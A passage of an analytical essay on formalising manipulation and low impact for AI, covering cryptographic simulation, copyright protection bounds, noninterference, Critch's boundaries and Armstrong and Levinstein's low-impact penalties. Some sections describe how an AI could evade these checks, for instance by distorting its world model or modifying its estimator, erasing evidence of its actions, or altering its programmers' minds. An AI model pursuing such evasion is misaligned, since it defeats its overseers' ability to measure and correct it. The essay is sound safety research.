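| Every relevant figure and a sound explanation | Passes | Fails | Passes |

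With the bare list as the standard, the teacher does slightly worse than the misleading adviser, because the teacher moved the man 48 percentage points from his unaided guess and the adviser moved him 45. The verdicts in the last row are the ones most people would want, but only because the definition of the ideal world includes the words "relevant" and "sound". A mathematician can define those words for a question about probability. But if the man asks whether he *should* have the operation, there are sound arguments on both sides, and the trusted party can't give him all of them. Letting the AI choose which ones he hears would bring back the problem of selective facts. So the moral question of what counts as manipulation, on which philosophers disagree, becomes the question of what the trusted party should say.

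Cryptographic definitions depend on their ideal worlds in the same way. If two colleagues use a secure protocol to compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own salary to find the other's. The protocol is still secure, because a trusted party who announced the sum would have revealed just as much. The colleagues have to decide for themselves whether they should compute the sum.

Like other two-world definitions, the test needs no list of manipulative tactics, but it detects only tactics that work. A man who would ignore the rarity of the disease even when given the bare list would end up at 95% in both worlds, so the AI's selection of facts would pass.

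### Why a listener can't be rewound

Applying the test to a real conversation requires finding out what the listener would have decided in the ideal world. Cryptographers often handle the corresponding problem by rewinding, which Lindell explains with a proof about colouring.

Suppose Nora knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and she wants to prove this to Tom without showing him the colouring. In each round she randomly swaps the three colours, seals each country's colour in a separate envelope, and lets Tom pick a border. She opens the two envelopes for that border, and he checks that the colours differ. If the map has 50 borders and Nora has no valid colouring, Tom has at least a one-in-50 chance of catching her in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, her chance of avoiding detection is less than two in a billion.

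The simulator has no valid colouring either. It guesses which border Tom will pick, puts two different colours in the envelopes on either side of it, and puts junk in the rest. If Tom picks a different border, the simulator returns him to the start of the round and tries again. A round takes 50 attempts on average, and the failed ones don't appear in the final record. This requires "Tom" to be a program that the simulator can restore to an earlier state, which Lindell compares to restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine. The procedure shows that Tom gains nothing, because he could run it on a copy of himself. Nora can't reset the real Tom, so she can't cheat this way.

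Once the man has heard the misleading version, nobody can rewind him to his earlier state and give him the full list of figures instead. Researchers can give different versions to different groups, but this measures the average effect, not what this man would have done. Canetti's framework is closer to the human case because it treats users as part of the environment, which the simulator may not rewind. Its proofs can ignore how users think because users receive practically the same messages in both worlds, so their reactions must be practically the same too. The advice test allows the AI to use different words from the trusted party as long as they have the same effect on the listener, and checking that requires a model of the listener.

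Such a model would itself be a tool for manipulation. A cryptographer's simulator only has to exist in a proof, but the listener's simulator would have to be run, and it would have to predict accurately how he responds to different messages. Whoever had it could rewind it and try another message as often as they liked. If one candidate message in a hundred would change the man's decision, trying 300 of them on the model would find at least one with a probability of about 95%, and he would hear only that one. A model of an average listener would be less dangerous, but it couldn't show what an unusually anxious man would have decided.

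### A trial in copyright law

Copyright is another social norm that researchers have tried to capture by comparing two worlds. In the United States, a copyright holder who sues has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who happen to write the same poem independently have not infringed each other's rights. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare an AI model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, copyrighted work C and output y,

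p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

This resembles differential privacy with δ = 0, except that it limits only increases in probability and applies to the model's outputs, not the model itself. A model could store its entire training set and still comply if it never reproduced any of it. The tolerance can also be much larger. With k = 20, the probability of an output can rise by a factor of about a million, which could turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a certainty. For copyright this may be acceptable, because the chance that the safe model reproduces a text by accident shrinks exponentially with the text's length. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition does not count this against the model. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

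Their basic method splits the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to 1. For any work, at least one of the two models was trained without it and serves as the safe model. If the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions for a prompt is d, the smaller probabilities sum to 1 − d, so after rescaling no output is more than 1/(1 − d) times as likely as under the safe model. For example, a distance of 0.5 gives a factor of 2, or k = 1.

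Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this method can still produce verbatim copies. He imagines a training procedure that builds a lookup table from descriptions to works. A user describes the ideas in Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* without using its text. The model trained on the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other output 0, while the other model gives the book a tiny probability. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is therefore above zero only for the book, and rescaling raises it to 1. The method's guarantee still holds, but it is worthless for this prompt because d is so close to 1.

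Requiring a small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because users can ask many questions. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct the whole training set. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. With k = 0.1, the real model may use a coin that lands heads 53.6% of the time if a digit in its training data is 1, and 46.4% of the time if it is 0. Asking about the same digit some 1,000 times reveals it with 99% confidence. A test for advice that examined one message at a time would have the same weakness, since an AI could mislead someone gradually over a long conversation.

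Other critics object to the comparison itself. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, argue that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. This objection applies to manipulation too. A salesman who deceives a customer is still at fault even if the shop next door would have deceived her in the same way and sold her the same thing.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that copyright can't be "reduced to privacy". According to Cohen, they consider privacy-style definitions too strict because they restrict lawful uses, including fair use and the use of ideas. They also consider them too lenient because a protected passage may appear in many other training works, so removing one work leaves it available. Cohen agrees with both points but says it is a straw man to claim that anyone wanted such a reduction. He wants conditions that are sufficient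 to prevent infringement, so he sees excessive strictness as a drawback but excessive leniency as unacceptable. Vyas and colleagues had written that their work cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in every setting, and that the acceptable k and the choice of safe model depend on the application.

Cohen's alternative borrows from the "clean room", a practice in which a company gives engineers the specification of a rival's product but never the product itself. He compares a user's whole interaction with a model, over any number of prompts, with the same user's interaction with a model trained on the same data minus the work and everything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to copy the work in the clean room, the definition requires that she also be unlikely to copy it in reality.

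Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this, provided that no copyrighted work gives rise to more than one item in the training data. With δ = 0, the user's chance of copying is at most (e^ε × N + 1) times her clean-room chance, where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data. For ε = 5 and N = 200,000, that factor is about 30 million. To keep that limit at 10%, she would need a clean-room chance of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a chance between one in a million and one in a billion. Nobody, including the user, can check this, and Cohen concedes that he has no good argument for it: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." The advice test needs a similar assumption, that the listener reasons tolerably well when a trusted party gives him the facts.

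*Trustworthy Machine Learning through Data-Specific Indistinguishability* (Xiao, Yang and Suh, 2025) presents a newer framework that applies the same kind of comparison to several problems. A developer chooses a list of safe reference models, then adds just enough noise in training to make the real model hard to tell from each of them. For copyright, each reference leaves out one artist's work. To guard against sabotage when one of several data suppliers may be malicious, each reference leaves out one supplier's data. At least one reference is then clean. The real model is close to every reference, so it is close to the clean one, and nobody needs to know which one that is. Differential privacy requires closeness for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, which takes far more noise in large models. This framework can use less because it limits the influence of data and does not need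 to keep the data secret.

One could try the same approach with advice by requiring an AI's answers to be close to those of every member of a panel of advisers, at least one of whom is honest. But this works only if the panel largely agrees. If the total variation distance between two advisers' answers is 0.8, the AI's answers must be at least 0.4 away from those of one of the two.

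## What does noninterference forbid, and could it protect people from an AI?

Noninterference requires that changing specified inputs to a system never changes specified outputs. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computers shared by people, some of whom hold secrets the others must not learn. Unlike a simulation-based test for advice, it needs nobody to decide what a trusted party would say.

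Older rules for such computers listed who could read or write each file. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) objects that these rules describe a mechanism, and that it is easy to build a plainly insecure system that follows them exactly. Noninterference specifies only what the mechanism must achieve.

### Deleting the secret commands

Suppose Hana has clearance to see secrets, Luis does not, and both type commands into the same machine. Hana saves a report, Luis saves a memo, and Luis then asks how much disk space is left. To find out whether Hana influenced the answer, we "purge" the sequence, which means deleting all her commands, and run the machine again from the start. If the machine counts Hana's report as used space, Luis gets a larger number in the second run, so he could learn something about what she had done from the first answer.

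In general, let answer(α, a) be the machine's reply to command a after it has processed the sequence of commands α. A machine with no randomness satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α and every command a that Luis might type,

answer(α, a) = answer(purge(α), a)

Rushby describes the action a as an experiment that Luis performs to learn about α. In the guessing game, Luis is the distinguisher, the two sequences are the two worlds, and his advantage must be exactly zero.

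Nobody can try every sequence, because there are infinitely many. Rushby proves a version of what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem, which replaces the sequences with checks on single commands. The designer first says which states of the machine look alike to Luis, and then shows that:

1. In two states that look alike to Luis, his commands get the same answers.
2. No command of Hana's changes how the machine's state looks to him.
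3. Any command, given in two states that look alike to him, leads to two states that again look alike.

Noninterference then follows for command sequences of any length, because each of Hana's commands has no effect on what Luis sees. This is an advantage over differential privacy, where many small effects could add up to a large one.

### Programs that pass and fail

Each program in the table receives a secret number h and a public number x. The outsider knows x and sees what the program prints.

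| Program | Does it satisfy noninterference? |
|---|---|
| Save h. Print x + 1. | Yes |
| If h is above 100, print 1. Otherwise print 0. | No |
| Count up to h. Print x + 1. | Only if the outsider has no clock |
| If h is above 100, run forever. Otherwise print x + 1. | Only if the outsider cannot learn from silence |

The second program never prints the secret, and a filter that searched its output for h would usually find nothing. It still leaks information through the branch, because an output of 1 reveals that h is above 100. The third program prints the same number whatever h is, but prints it later when h is large. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the view, as it did in the guessing game. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) points out that one widely used definition deliberately ignores leaks like the one in the last row.

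### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a log shows that h was 150 and the program printed 1. The second program in the table could have produced this log, but so could a program that always prints 1. Only the program in the table leaks information about h, and an analyst can't tell from the log which of the two ran.

For many other rules, a single log can show a violation. One example is a rule that a system must never write to the network after reading a file. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules trace properties because each run obeys or breaks them by itself. Noninterference belongs to a wider class they call hyperproperties. It permits a run only if the system has a matching run, without Hana's commands, in which Luis sees the same things. A monitor that reads an AI's transcripts can therefore catch a forbidden phrase or purchase, but it can't determine from them whether a user who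 voted for the candidate the AI recommended would have done so anyway.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that a system can lose the property when its range of behaviour narrows. Their example is a program that prints 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three arbitrarily. Its *possible* outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule about possible outputs. If a programmer narrows it to always print the secret, the new program does nothing the old one couldn't have done, but it always reveals the secret. So if a regulator approves an AI's range of behaviour under such a rule, further training could make the AI violate the rule merely by narrowing that range.

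Probabilistic noninterference would also have rejected the original program. If the program picks each option a third of the time, it prints the secret bit with probability 2/3, and the total variation distance between the output distributions for the two possible secrets is 1/3. The rule requires that distance to be zero.

### From secrets to decisions

So far we have discussed protecting secrets, which security researchers call confidentiality. They use the same mathematics for integrity, which means keeping untrusted inputs from affecting something people rely on. A bank, for example, wants to ensure that text from a stranger's email can't change the destination of a payment. For integrity, they purge the untrusted inputs and protect the trusted outputs.

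Noninterference could protect confidentiality, by keeping a person's private data from affecting an AI's outputs, or integrity, by keeping the AI's outputs from affecting the person's decisions. The integrity version is the one relevant to manipulation and low impact. It requires that the person would make the same choices if all the AI's actions were removed. Without exemptions, even good advice would break this rule if it changed her choices.

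Security researchers met the same difficulty decades ago. Rushby considers a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The text of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address bypasses the unit because the network's switches need to read it. The side that receives the plain messages influences the side that sends them out, and the designer wants to specify that it does so only through the encryption unit and the bypass, which are the permitted flows.

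To allow for approved components, the definition has to make the deletion of a command depend on what happens later in the sequence, because a command may have an influence only if one of those components acts after it. Rushby recounts that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at this was wrong, as they recognised themselves, and that Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory treatment. He argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also wrong, and he used a computer to check the proof of his own version.

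Suppose a company lets an AI influence customers only through a human editor. The AI drafts a letter, the editor approves it and the company sends it. The purge keeps the draft because the editor acted after it. If the AI instead changes the letter after she has approved it, the purge deletes the change. The customers would read a different letter in the purged run, so the system has broken the rule. Some systems for language-model agents now enforce rules of this kind. Other researchers limit how many bits may leak instead of the direction in which information may flow.

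Rushby notes in a footnote that "it is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." I think most of the difficulty for AI lies in that problem.

The bypass could carry a secret that someone had encoded in the addresses, and the editor could approve a misleading letter because the AI had misled her too. Both systems would still satisfy the definition, which restricts the route an influence takes but not its content.

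### Testing a system from outside

An analyst who has a program's code can try to prove noninterference. Her task is harder if somebody else owns the system. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) examines whether Google used people's browsing to choose the advertisements they saw. The analyst in this paper has no access to the code, cannot return the system to an earlier state, controls only some inputs and sees only some outputs.

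An analysis that observes only a system's inputs and outputs provably cannot be certain whether the system has a flow. Suppose it reports a flow after some series of inputs and outputs. A system that produces those same outputs whatever anyone types would have led to the same report, even though it has no flow. A report of noninterference could also be wrong, since the system might have responded differently to inputs that the analyst never tried.

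Interference is much easier to prove in a system that can be reset. A developer with a copy of a deterministic model can run two input sequences from the same starting state, and a single difference in the protected outputs proves interference. Nobody can do this with Google's live advertising system, or with a person who has already talked to an AI.

Tschantz and colleagues get around the problem by proving that interference is the same thing as a causal effect. A system interferes exactly when, for some fixed setting of the other inputs, changing the secret inputs changes the probability distribution of the protected outputs. An analyst can therefore test for interference with the methods medical researchers use to test a drug, which provide a known error rate rather than certainty.

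In the main experiment, the researchers started ten fresh browsers and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars while the other five waited. Each browser then collected up to 50 text ads from the home page of the Times of India. The researchers counted the ads in each group that contained words such as "BMW" or "vehicle" and took the difference between the two counts.

The researchers used a permutation test to judge whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. If visiting car websites has no effect, the labels "visited" and "waited" are arbitrary, so every division of the ten browsers into two groups of five was equally likely to give a large difference. There are 252 such divisions. The test calculates the difference for each one and gives the fraction that match or exceed the real difference. If the real division gives the largest difference, that fraction is 1/252,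 or about 0.4%. They repeated the experiment 20 times, and the fraction was below the usual 5% threshold in 18 of them.

Other ways of analysing the same ads gave very different results. Checking only whether each browser had seen any car ad gave no significant results in 20 attempts. A standard chi-squared test, which treats every ad as an independent observation, gave a significant result in all 20. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with two groups that had both stayed idle, the chi-squared test gave a significant result 12 times out of 20. The other methods each did so once, which is what a 5% threshold should lead to. Ads shown to the same browser tend to resemble each other, so hundreds of ads from ten browsers provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent ones. A trial of an AI adviser would risk the same false positives if it treated each message, rather than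 each person, as an independent observation.

The browsers also affected one another. In one comparison, browsers running alone received 37 different ads, and browsers running alongside seven others received 25. Many statistical methods assume that subjects don't affect one another, but a permutation test for whether *any* effect exists remains valid when they do. This is useful for testing AI, because the people in a trial may talk to each other.

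A statistically significant result shows that information flows somewhere, but not necessarily within the system being investigated. For example, Google might pass a visitor's interests to an advertiser, who then bids differently and so changes which ads appear. Google alone could then satisfy noninterference even though the combined system of Google and its advertisers violates it.

A test that finds no effect shows much less. The method that found nothing in 20 attempts was examining data that contained an effect, but it was not sensitive enough to detect it. An experiment can also end too early. When Tschantz and colleagues sent one browser to websites popular with women and another to websites popular with men, Google's settings page showed no gender for either until about 30 hours had passed. They also found no effects on the Fox News website, although it carried Google's ads. They argue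 that showing noninterference by experiment would require trying every possible statistic on every possible sequence of inputs, so the analyst needs a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory. The eight-week chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues, for example, puts a bound on the average change in attitudes to a basic income, but provides little evidence about participants' other opinions or the effects of longer use.

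### Boundaries around people

The best-known attempt to protect people with a rule of this kind comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he wants to define what separates a living system from its surroundings, so that an AI could respect the separation. He lists eight problems in AI alignment that such a definition might help with, including how to measure and penalise side effects.

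At each moment t, he divides the world into four parts. For a person, they are roughly as follows:

- **V** is her inside, including her thoughts. Critch calls it the viscera.
- **A** is the active part of her boundary, such as her hands and voice, through which she affects the world.
- **P** is the passive part, such as her eyes and ears, through which the world affects her.
- **E** is the environment, which is everything else.

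Statisticians call a set of variables a Markov blanket if, once you know their values, the variables on one side tell you nothing more about those on the other. Critch's idea is that A and P form an approximate Markov blanket around V. He measures how badly the blanket fails in the inward direction by its infiltration:

infiltration = aggregate over t of I( V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

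Here I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits Y adds to a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. The formula measures how much the environment helps to predict her next thoughts and actions once we know her present thoughts, actions and perceptions. The aggregate could be the average or the maximum over time.

Suppose a visitor rings a woman's doorbell and she gets up. The visitor influenced her only through the sound that reached her ears. Given that sound, knowing about the visitor doesn't help predict what she does, so infiltration is zero. Now suppose an implant in her arm receives the result of a coin toss in another city every minute and raises the arm on heads. She perceives nothing of the toss beforehand. Knowing the result adds one bit of information about what her arm will do next, so infiltration is one bit a minute. If the implant were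 active only one minute in a thousand, the average would fall to 0.001 bits a minute, but the maximum would still be one bit.

Zero infiltration resembles noninterference that permits information to flow in through the senses. Critch proves that a decision rule whose only inputs are a person's own state and perceptions can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is zero. This makes precise the idea that her decisions are her own. He defines exfiltration the same way for information flowing outward. It would detect somebody reading her mind directly, but not an AI that worked out her thoughts from what she said and did, because that information leaves through A.

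None of this refers to anyone's preferences, which makes it appealing for AI safety. Critch suspects, though he labels this speculation, that living systems with very different preferences could still agree on norms about boundaries, because information and causation mean the same thing to all of them.

Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, which he counts as respectful if each opens according to its own decision rule. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) more simply equates violation with infiltration. This definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out the exception for consent.

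### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, hoped to base safety specifications on boundaries. In his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, people and AI systems build a formal model of the world. A powerful AI, kept isolated, proposes plans for limited tasks, and nobody carries out a plan without a proof that it meets certain safety criteria in the model. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) quotes the hypothesis on which this approach depends, which is that people can find a set of understandable features of the future such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Dalrymple's main candidates for these features were violations of human boundaries.

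Such criteria would be far less ambitious than a complete account of human values. They would prohibit violence and pandemics, for instance, but would not require an AI to cure cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a published conversation, Lakin and Dalrymple (2024) agree that boundaries alone are not enough for safety and that a specification would also need to cover things such as clean air and water. Dalrymple says he aims to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding humans from cooperation.

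He also raises the problem of consent there. A patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumour, and an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. He thought Critch's larger idea of "boundary protocols", under which people could agree to crossings, would solve this, but he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

### Can the measure find a person?

One objection is that people move. Demski, another alignment researcher, considered a model whose variables describe small regions of space and time, according to Lakin's summary in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. A grasshopper in the model may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A fixed set of regions that covers both paths includes empty air, and one that covers only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves out part of the grasshopper.

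Defenders replied that the variables need not be places. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a valid variable wherever the grasshopper is. Demski accepted that his argument had assumed too much and withdrew its general conclusion. But variables like this do not come from a low-level causal model of the world, so it is harder to say which way influence runs between them. Critch's division into active and passive parts needs those directions. Using such a variable also requires identifying the grasshopper first.

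Critch's model advances in time steps, which causes a related difficulty. He doesn't consider their length crucial, but if a step lasts a second, a shout in the street can reach a woman's ears and change her thoughts within one step. Her perceptions at the start of the step don't include the shout, so the formula counts ordinary hearing as infiltration. Dalrymple calls the single clock "clearly inadequate" and would prefer a model that records only which events can influence which others.

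A deeper problem is that mutual information depends on how often things happen. Suppose an AI could move the woman's arm through the implant whenever it liked, but had only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each minute. The infiltration would be about 0.00002 bits a minute, even if one takes the maximum over time. If the AI never used the implant, the infiltration would be zero, although the AI would still have complete control of her arm. An analyst who assumed a different distribution of events would get a different number for the same woman and implant.

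The equivalence between interference and causal effect suggests intervening instead of observing. An experimenter would send the implant a command in one trial and none in another, keep everything else the same, and compare what her arm does. The implant would then fail the test however rarely the AI used it. But everybody would fail a test that allowed every possible intervention, since a bullet can pierce any human body. The definition would have to say which outside events count, for example only those that the AI brings about, and compare them with a baseline world. These are the same choices that made low impact hard to define. Critch's variables also describe everything inside a person, which nobody can measure or hold fixed.

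### Harm that crosses nothing

Even a perfect measure of infiltration would miss serious harms. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin (2024) proposes that low infiltration shows nothing has pierced a person's boundary. A reader responded with a list of test cases, and Dalrymple answered them, by then using a somewhat different definition. Under that definition, an act pierces a person's boundary if it worsens the predictions of a model that treats her as separate from her surroundings.

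| Act | Does it pierce her boundary? |
|---|---|
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably |
| Destroying all her sources of food | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure while she is dying | Definitely not |
| Distracting her by speaking | Probably not |
| Showing her an advertisement | Maybe |
| Offering her a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement she just saw | Definitely not |

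Dalrymple responds to the food case by saying that a specification also has to include positive goals, such as a supply of food and water. Some harms would be hard to cover by adding goals. Another commenter on Lakin's post points out that someone could hurt a man by creating and tormenting minds he cares about, without ever letting him know. A reader of Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how, and then stops. Lakin replies that stopping would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised to support them, which may be true, but infiltration does not measure broken promises.

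The last two rows of the table matter most for manipulation. Critch's formula takes a person's perceptions as given, so anything that reaches the person through them adds nothing to infiltration. If a swindler phones a man and talks him out of his savings, the man hears the swindler's words. Given those words, the swindler's true identity and intentions don't help predict what the man does next. Infiltration is therefore zero, as it would be if his daughter had phoned with good advice. A commenter on Lakin's earlier post objects that if attackers can take over your mind through your senses, it helps little to know that they can reach it no other way.

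The boundary could be drawn around a person's reasoning instead of her body. Lakin says that someone whose mental boundary is intact is not manipulated, which seems to require a boundary of this sort. But true statements have to cross it as well as lies, so the definition would again depend on an account of manipulation. Another commenter considers the extreme case in which the boundary encloses a person's entire state. Other people would then cross it constantly, and her implicit consent, rather than the boundary, would determine which crossings were acceptable.

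Dalrymple accepts that advertising is "a weak point" of the concept and says that protection from psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion, needs additional criteria. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AI systems would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would stop the swindler, but it would also rule out honest superhuman advisers. He also mentions a possible criterion for deception, but applying it requires a model of what people believe, and he doubts that beliefs about the world describe human minds entirely accurately.

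## Can low impact mean that nobody can later tell whether the AI was switched on?

Boundary measures such as infiltration deal with one person at a time, and some serious harms cross nobody's boundary. A definition of low impact has to cover the whole world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; online 2017) is the best-known attempt to define low impact by comparing two worlds. One of the several measures it proposes is based on undetectability, which it introduces with an imaginary inhabitant of 19th-century London who left no record. If we had a partial description of this person and all of today's evidence, but still couldn't tell whether they had existed, their impact was probably very low. Similarly, an AI would have a low impact if nobody could tell, decades later, whether it had ever been on.

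### A switch that might fail

The comparison needs a world in which the AI is off, even though its designers intend to turn it on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore make the start depend on a signal in a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They write X for the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. P(· | X) and P(· | ¬X) are the probability distributions over possible worlds with the AI on and off. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition was.

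The failure has to be random, for the same reason that a hospital testing its AI would have to switch it on and off at random. If the signal failed mainly during power cuts, the AI would have to make the world resemble one with a power cut. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that one could instead ask what X causes.

They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that people can't see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the worlds then comes from the AI's decisions and not from the news that it exists. The AI maximises

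U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is a penalty for the difference between the two worlds, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The score u needs an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Otherwise a big enough gain in u could pay for any amount of impact. The hard part is defining R.

### Sorting worlds into cells

A standard way to compare two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

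D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log( P(w) / Q(w) )

This measure is infinite here, because a completely described world w either contains the running AI or doesn't. If it does, its probability given ¬X is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Total variation distance doesn't help either. It equals 1, because a distinguisher can always tell the two cases apart by checking the switch.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse-graining, which sorts possible worlds into cells by the values of certain variables and treats all worlds in a cell as the same. Their examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the variables, because it would reveal whether the AI was on, but the consumption of the whole county could be. A cell can then contain both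 worlds with the AI and worlds without it. The divergence is finite as long as every cell that is possible with the AI is also possible without it, and vice versa.

They want millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. If V is a full list of values, the simplest penalty is the largest difference for any cell:

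R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

The paper gives no numerical examples, so this section's tests of its formulas are new. Suppose there are 40 yes/no variables. One records whether humanity is extinct, and the AI changes the answer from certainly no to certainly yes. The other 39 behave like fair coin tosses in both worlds. Every cell is then possible in only one of the worlds, where it has a probability of 2⁻³⁹. The penalty is about two in a trillion, although the two worlds are perfectly distinguishable. μ would have to exceed 550 billion for the penalty to outweigh a gain of 1 in u. Each additional coin toss halves the penalty, so adding variables for safety reduces safety.

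Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of this maximum might work, such as total variation distance or comparing the variables one at a time.

| What the AI does | Largest difference for a cell | Total variation distance | Largest difference for one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses one certain answer among 40 variables | 0.000000000002 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves each of a billion fair coins from 50% to 50.01% heads | Practically 0 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |
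| Makes two of 40 fair coins always match | 0.000000000001 | 0.5 | 0 |

Total variation distance detects the extinction, but it is also close to its maximum in the second row, where no variable has changed noticeably. With a billion variables, an AI might exceed any reasonable limit just by running. Checking one variable at a time avoids this problem but misses the change in the last row, where the AI has changed only the relationship between two variables. A designer could also check pairs and small groups, but would then have to decide which groups matter and how much each may change, and those decisions depend on human values.

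### The importance of knowing X

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures brings importance into the formula. It uses a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by how good they are according to some set of preferences. It also uses a set F of other facts about the world:

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ F of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |

The AI has a low impact if learning that it was on would hardly change anyone's expected score, whatever other facts they knew. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could choose a set of utility functions likely to include everything people care about. They exclude any function that directly scores whether the AI is on.

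In the extinction example, a function that gives 0 to worlds without people and 1 to all others makes R equal to 1, as it should. A utility function that gives every world either 0 or 1 is a distinguisher in the guessing game. If 𝒰 contained every function with values between 0 and 1, and S were empty, R would equal the total variation distance. With a smaller 𝒰, R leaves out differences that nobody cares about, provided 𝒰 contains the right functions.

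Taking the maximum over S can also make R large for an AI that has done nothing significant. If S described a tied election in enough detail, even a trivial effect of the AI might determine the winner.

### Searching the future for traces

The measure closest to the story of the Londoner examines a slice of the future, for example everything the AI could have influenced as it stands 50 years later. The examiner is an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The AI has only limited computing power, so it estimates what the ideal reasoner would conclude:

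R = E′ | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) |

Here g is an event in the slice, b is background knowledge from before the start, and E′ is the AI's estimate of the average. Assuming an unlimited examiner removes one weakness of computational indistinguishability, because an AI would gain nothing by hiding its effects from today's analysts. But as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, an examiner with unlimited power and complete data might always detect the AI, however little it did.

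They therefore propose measuring how much data the examiner needs. The examiner receives a random share ρ of the data in the slice, and R is the smallest share at which the expected ratio between the two probabilities, taken either way round, exceeds 10. An AI that had reorganised the planet would leave evidence everywhere, so a tiny share would be enough. Detecting a discreet AI might take almost all of the data.

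R therefore rises as impact falls, so it can't serve as the penalty in U = u − μR. Suppose 1% of the data is enough to reveal a destructive AI, but 90% is needed to reveal a discreet one. The discreet AI's penalty would then be 90 times as large. If nobody could ever detect an AI, no share of the data would be enough, and its penalty would be infinite under the usual convention for the minimum of an empty set. Using 1 − ρ as the penalty, and zero for an AI that stays undetected, would make the penalty rise with impact.

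The expected ratio also depends on which world is used for the average. Suppose the AI raises the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to 1%, and we observe only whether the catastrophe happened. If it did, the evidence favours "on" by 10,000 to 1. The ratio averages 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99, or about 101, when the AI is on, but exactly 1 when it is off, as if the AI had no effect. A likelihood ratio averaged over the world in its denominator, here the AI-off world, never exceeds 1, however different the two worlds are.

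The paper doesn't say which world's probabilities to use when averaging the ratios. An AI that expects to be on would presumably average over the world in which it is on. The average of the ratio with "off" in the numerator then can't exceed 1, so only the other ratio can constrain the AI. Suppose a peace treaty has an 85% chance of being signed without the AI, and the AI is certain to prevent it. If the data show only whether the treaty exists, the other ratio is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and the AI passes. Averaging each ratio over the world whose probability is in its numerator would fix this.

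A slice 50 years ahead also leaves out everything that happens before it. An AI could do terrible things for decades and then try to return the world to the state it would have been in without the AI. This would be very hard, because light carrying the evidence would already have left the Earth, but the attempt could be disastrous. The Arbital article on low impact describes similar incentives for an AI that minimises its distance from a world where it did nothing. Such an AI might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behaved as if it had never acted, or spread through other galaxies to keep everything there on its expected course.

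All these measures rely on the AI's own probability estimates, which it might be able to change. Naiff and Goel argue that an AI would have an incentive to distort its model of the world to make its plans appear low-impact. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the estimator as the output of a particular box, because the AI could modify the box.

### Chaos and prediction

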